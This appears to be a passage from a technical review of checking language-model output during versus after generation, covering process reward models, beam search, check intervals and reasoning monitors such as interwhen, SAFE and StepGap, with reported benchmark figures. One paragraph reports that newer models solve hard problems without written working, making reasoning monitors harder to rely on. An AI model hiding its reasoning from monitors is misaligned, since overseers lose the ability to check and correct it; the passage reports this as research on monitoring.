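Blocking a token can even hide a mistake. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to a column name that does not exist, 3% to "bonus" and 2% to "salary", which is the right one. Blocking the first option raises the other two to 60% and 40%. A query that would probably have failed with an error will now run, and more often than not it will return bonuses instead of salaries. A system that lets the model finish and then runs the query would at least detect the failure. It is therefore useful to record how much probability the constraint removed, since a large amount suggests that the model was unsure or mistaken.

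### Scoring steps to guide a search

Ordinary reasoning has no grammar to enforce, so many systems instead use a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) helped make these models popular. Later researchers found a cheaper way to produce training data by sampling several continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer.

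In a beam search, the system keeps a few partial solutions, writes several possible next steps for each, scores them and continues only the best. With a perfect scorer, this can save a lot of work. For example, someone typing letters at random needs 26 attempts on average to hit a given letter. Typing a given four-letter word therefore takes 104 attempts on average if a checker confirms each letter as it comes, but 456,976 if it checks only whole words.

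Real scorers are far from perfect. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using the same process reward model. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answered questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no scorer | 47.9% |
| Majority vote among 25 solutions, no scorer | 56.2% |
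| Vote among 25 finished solutions, weighted by their scores | 59.4% |
| Beam search that keeps the highest-scoring steps | 46.0% |
| The same beam search, with a vote among its finished solutions | 57.0% |
| Random choice of steps, guided by their scores | 61.8% |

Weighting the final vote by the scorer's ratings raised accuracy by 3.2 points over an ordinary vote. A beam search that used the scorer and returned one solution did slightly worse than using no scorer, even though it generated about a third more tokens than the weighted vote. Beam search repeatedly keeps the steps with the highest scores, including steps that the scorer overrates, so the partial solutions can all end up with the same mistake.

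The effect of beam search depended on the subject. On competition mathematics, which resembled the scorer's training data, it raised accuracy from 70.6% for a single solution to 77.4%, but weighting finished solutions did better, at 80.5%. On common-sense questions, beam search lowered accuracy from 35.1% to 31.1%.

The last method in the table also acts during generation, but it follows the scores less rigidly. The generator proposes a step, and the system accepts it with probability V^α, where V is the scorer's estimate that the step is correct and α controls the strictness. At α = 10, a step with a score of 0.95 has a 60% chance of being accepted, and one with a score of 0.7 has a 3% chance. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a vote. Because the selection is partly random,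 a single overrated step is less likely to determine all five solutions.

A step can also be correct without making progress toward the answer. For example, a model may restate the problem or list its constraints, and the scorer will rightly find no error. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. Using both scores raised average accuracy to 63.1%.

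### Varying the interval between checks

Checking every step and checking only the end are two extremes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested intervals in between with the same kind of scorer. Their method keeps B₁ partial solutions, extends each by g − 1 steps without a check, and then writes B₂ possible next steps for each and scores them. If a solution has L steps, the system has to generate about

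B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L/g

steps and make B₁ × B₂ × L/g calls to the scorer. For example, take solutions of 12 steps with B₁ = B₂ = 4. Checking every step requires 192 generated steps and 192 scores, while checking every third step requires 96 and 64. The system can spend what it saves on more candidate solutions or a better scorer.

The best interval between checks depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 88% on a standard set of competition problems with a check at every third step, but needed about four times as much computation to reach 87.5% with a check at every step. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best on the same problems with a check at every step. Frequent checks also worked better when very little computation was available.

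On harder problems from AIME, less frequent checks tended to work better for all the generators once the budget was large enough. Chen and colleagues suggest either that hard problems benefit from a broader search or that the scorer is less reliable on them. Many of the frequent checks were also redundant, since more than half the time the score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps.

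These experiments are among the better tests of timing because they compare intervals at equal computation, but they cover only small models from 2024. There is no general rule yet for choosing an interval. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) says that a rigorous theory of this choice is still missing and proposes one.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

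Some systems have a model read the unfinished answer, find a specific violation and send the generator an explanation instead of a score, which doesn't show what to change.

The system in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) copies the generator's session at regular intervals and prompts the copy to extract the facts that a check needs, such as the moves made so far in a maze. A program then tests these facts against a rule and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that the text does not yet contain enough information.

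The generator keeps writing during the check, but it must wait for the result before taking any action that changes something in the outside world, such as issuing a refund. If a rule fails, the system deletes the text written since the copy was made, adds the program's explanation and lets the generator continue. After five corrections, the system stops and returns "No solution".

For tasks with a written policy, a language model writes the checking programs in advance. One shop's policy requires refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the original payment source, so the program compares the refund account with the account that paid before the refund goes through.

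Bhat and colleagues tested this on customer service tasks for a telephone company, using the small open model Qwen3-30B.

| Checks | Success rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Also rules based on past failures | 71.1% | 97% |
| Also a check that all necessary actions appear | 87.7% | 97% |

Most of the gain came from rules that the policy did not contain. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 gigabytes of data, while the benchmark required exactly 2. Rules learned from a benchmark's failures may fit that benchmark better than real customers, so the 10-point gain from the written policy is a safer guide to what a new user could expect. With all the checks, GPT-5.4 mini also improved, from 71.5% to 94.7%. On a harder benchmark, the larger GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

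*SAFE*, by Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), checks facts with a separate model of 8 billion parameters. The generator receives a question and ten passages, and each of its steps may take one fact from a passage or draw one inference. The checker compares every step with the passages. If it finds an error, it outputs the error type, an explanation and a suggested next step. In one case, the question was whether two lakes were in the same country. The generator placed Lake Eden in New York because a passage mentioned a town called Eden there. The generator's review of its own work missed the error, but the checker cited the passage that puts the lake in Alberta, Canada.

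Across five generators and three benchmarks, average accuracy was 76.7% without checks, 75.2% when the generators checked their own steps, and 85.6% with a separate checker. On small samples, two stronger models gained about 3 percentage points. The method used fewer than 15 model calls per question on average.

The result may overstate the benefit in ordinary use, for two reasons. Kwon and colleagues had removed questions whose answers they could not trace through the passages, which favours a checker trained to trace them. The checker's suggestions also sometimes contained the answer to a step, as with Lake Eden. Gemma-3-12B scored 81.9% when the checker only explained the error and 85.5% when it only made suggestions, so part of the gain comes from a second model helping to solve the problem. Kwon and colleagues did not compare this with having the same checker read the finished answer.

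*StepGap*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), checks models that search for evidence as they reason. It distinguishes three faults and assigns a remedy to each:

- If the evidence contradicts a claim, the model should withdraw the claim.
- If the evidence is about something else, the model should search again.
- If the evidence is relevant but does not establish the claim, the model should search for the missing link.

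On 181 steps labelled by people, the checker had an F1 score of 72.0, not significantly higher than the 70.1 scored by a version that used only language models. Ji and colleagues then used the checker to reward a small model during training, which raised the model's share of exactly correct answers from 32.1% to 35.4%. Using the checker this way does not slow down the model's later answers.

Their study also shows how a bad step checker can look good. Suppose researchers count a success whenever a checker flags any step of a wrong answer. If a share w of answers is wrong, a checker that flags everything has a catch rate of 1 and a precision of w, so its F1 score is

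2w / (1 + w)

In this test, where 84% of answers were wrong, the score is 0.91. Two of the alternative checkers reached this level by flagging about 95% of all steps, but they were no better than chance at telling good steps from bad.

All these monitors depend on written reasoning, and future models may produce less of it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

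### The same checks at both times

Bhat and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons of timing. In one version, the model wrote a complete answer, checking programs tested it, and the model tried again if the answer failed. The other version also ran the same programs during the reasoning. Both allowed up to four attempts. Token use is measured relative to a single ordinary answer.

| Task | Accuracy, end only | Accuracy, during and end | Tokens, end only | Tokens, during and end |
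|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzle) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 106% | 69% |
| Large logic puzzles | 97.4% | 99.5% | 145% | 117% |
| Writing code | 64.0% | 76.5% | 216% | 226% |
| Questions about mazes | 88.8% | 97.9% | 100% | 133% |
| Questions about maps | 74.8% | 85.3% | 100% | 154% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. The final answer is an equation, so a check at the end can test it completely. Checking during generation reached the same accuracy as checking at the end and used about a third fewer tokens. On the large logic puzzles, it saved a similar share of tokens and was slightly more accurate.

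In the maze and map tasks, the gain from early checks comes at least partly from giving the checker more to read, so these results support early checking less strongly than they appear to. The questions were multiple-choice, and with checks only at the end, token use stayed at about 100% whether the model had two attempts or four. The programs must therefore have rejected almost no answers, apparently because they could not tell from the final choice whether it was right. During the reasoning, they could read the individual moves. A program that extracted the same moves from the finished reasoning trace might have found the same errors, but the researchers did not test this.

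*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, by Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), compares two ways of correcting an answer using the same checker verdicts. The checker, a small model, judged each sentence. In Streaming-VR, GPT-4o rewrote only the sentences that failed, in order. In the alternative, GPT-4o rewrote the whole answer if any sentence had failed. The table shows factual scores for questions with several correct answers, when the generators had no passages to consult.

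| Generator | Original answer | Whole answer rewritten | Failed sentences rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 |

The two methods produced answers of equal quality. Rewriting single sentences used 39.8% fewer tokens on these questions and 31.5% fewer on a second benchmark. In a separate measurement with Llama as the rewriter, rewriting single sentences took 3.07 seconds per answer, compared with 5.98 for the other method. Both methods made GPT-4o's own answers worse, which Ko and colleagues attribute to overcorrecting answers that were already good.

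The method is designed to run during generation, but the researchers tested it on finished answers that they split into sentences, so the generator never continued from a corrected sentence. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of small repairs, which a second pass could also make after the answer is complete. It can't show whether early correction prevents later errors.

### What waiting costs

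Delaying a check is most wasteful when the rest of the answer depends on the error. Suppose a model makes an error at token 500 of a 3,000-token answer. A checker running during generation detects it 20 tokens later, and the correction message takes another 30 tokens. The table compares this with three ways of repairing the finished answer.

| Check and repair | Total tokens written |
|---|---|
| Early check, continue from the slip | 3,050 |
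| End check, replace the faulty line | about 3,050 |
| End check, rewrite everything after the slip | 5,500 |
| End check, rewrite the whole answer | 6,000 |

If the error is an isolated date or name, replacing one line after the answer is finished takes no more computation than an early repair. If every later calculation uses the wrong figure, the system has to rewrite at least the last 2,500 tokens. Most models write from left to right and, as *Answering While You Type* (2026) explains, such models cannot insert text in the middle, so they have to rewrite everything after a rejected token. To make a small repair, the system needs a separate editing step, in which the model writes a replacement and a program puts it in place. Diffusion language models do not have this limitation because they can change any part of a text.

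The average saving depends on how often such slips occur. If one answer in five contains this slip and the model has to rewrite everything after it when the check comes at the end, early checking reduces the average from 3,500 tokens to 3,010, or by 14%. An equation checker on a CPU uses much less compute than this saves. A monitor that calls a language model after every step could easily use more, since it also has to check the four correct answers.

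It is harder to establish how often one error causes the next. Ko and colleagues looked at answers with at least one false sentence. In 26.3% of these answers on one benchmark and 48.9% on the other, every sentence from the first false one to the end was false. These figures don't prove that the first error caused the others, because a model that knows little about a subject may make several independent mistakes. The count also seems to include answers in which only the last sentence was false.

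Similarly, Kwon and colleagues found that 59% of the errors their checker detected were in the first three steps. This supports checking early, although short solutions have few later steps where an error could appear. The planted-error experiments described earlier are better evidence that errors spread.

Chat assistants usually display text as the model writes it, so a correction at the end comes after the user has read the mistake and perhaps acted on it. The system could hide the answer until the check is complete, but at 100 tokens a second, the user would wait 30 seconds for the first word of a 3,000-token answer. If the system checks each sentence as the model writes it, it only has to hold back the latest one.

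The timing of a check matters even more when an agent acts in the outside world. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong account, a check at the end can detect the mistake but can't recover the money. Such actions need an early check even if it is slow, so interwhen makes the generator wait only before them. By contrast, a pull request doesn't change the codebase until someone merges it, so software teams lose little by reviewing it when it is complete.

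### What only a finished answer shows

A checker can't detect an omission until the generator has stopped. If a user asks for the costs, benefits and risks of a plan, an answer that has covered only the costs so far may still cover the rest. Under interwhen's rules, the result would be "unknown" until the end. In the telephone company tasks, checking that no necessary action was missing raised the success rate by 16.6 points, even though the system was already checking the individual actions.

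Contradictions can also appear late in the text. A report might give annual growth as 8% in its summary and 5% in a table nine pages later. A checker that stores the summary can detect the conflict when the table appears, but the error may be in the summary, and fixing it would mean revising text that has already passed the check.

An answer can also fail to meet the request even when every part of it is correct. In one example from Kwon and colleagues, the task was to name whichever of two films had the director who died earlier. A generator that reviewed its own steps found both dates, compared them correctly and then gave the director's name instead of the film's title. This mistake could not have appeared before the final line. Aletheia's technically correct but irrelevant answers to Erdős problems are a more serious case.

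A checker that waits for the finished answer can also see which early errors the model corrected by itself. Reasoning traces contain guesses, abandoned approaches and assumptions that the model makes only to refute them, and a checker that runs during generation may flag all of these. Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long trace. If each of 100 correct steps independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the checker will interrupt about 63% of fully correct solutions at least once.

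Bhat and colleagues use a simple model to work out when such interruptions do more harm than good. At each step, correct reasoning goes wrong with probability δ, and faulty reasoning recovers without help with probability γ. After many steps, the chance that the reasoning is on track approaches

γ / (γ + δ)

Suppose a checker has catch rate r and false alarm rate f. Its feedback repairs faulty reasoning with probability s and makes correct reasoning go wrong with probability b. With the checker added, the chance of recovering at each step changes from γ to r·s + (1 − r)·γ in the formula, and the chance of going wrong changes from δ to f·b + (1 − f)·δ.

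The table applies this to two invented generators. Both go wrong in 2% of steps and have the same checker, with r = 0.5, f = 0.05, s = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

| | Rarely recovers (γ = 1%) | Often recovers (γ = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| On track without checks | 33% | 91% |
| On track with checks | 85% | 89% |

The checker greatly helps the first generator but slightly harms the second, which would have corrected most of its errors anyway. This fits the finding that weaker generators benefit from more frequent checks. A checker that works well with one model may therefore need a lower false alarm rate, or gentler feedback, when used with a better model. When false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest wording the feedback as advice to consider "if appropriate".

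The researchers estimated these probabilities for two rules in the telephone company tasks. Without checks, the agent broke them in 45% of steps and never recovered. The checking programs made no mistakes on these rules, and their feedback always worked, so compliance rose from 62% to 100%. Few tasks have rules this easy to check. A less reliable checker can hold its objections until the generator finishes, then raise only those that the finished answer has not resolved.
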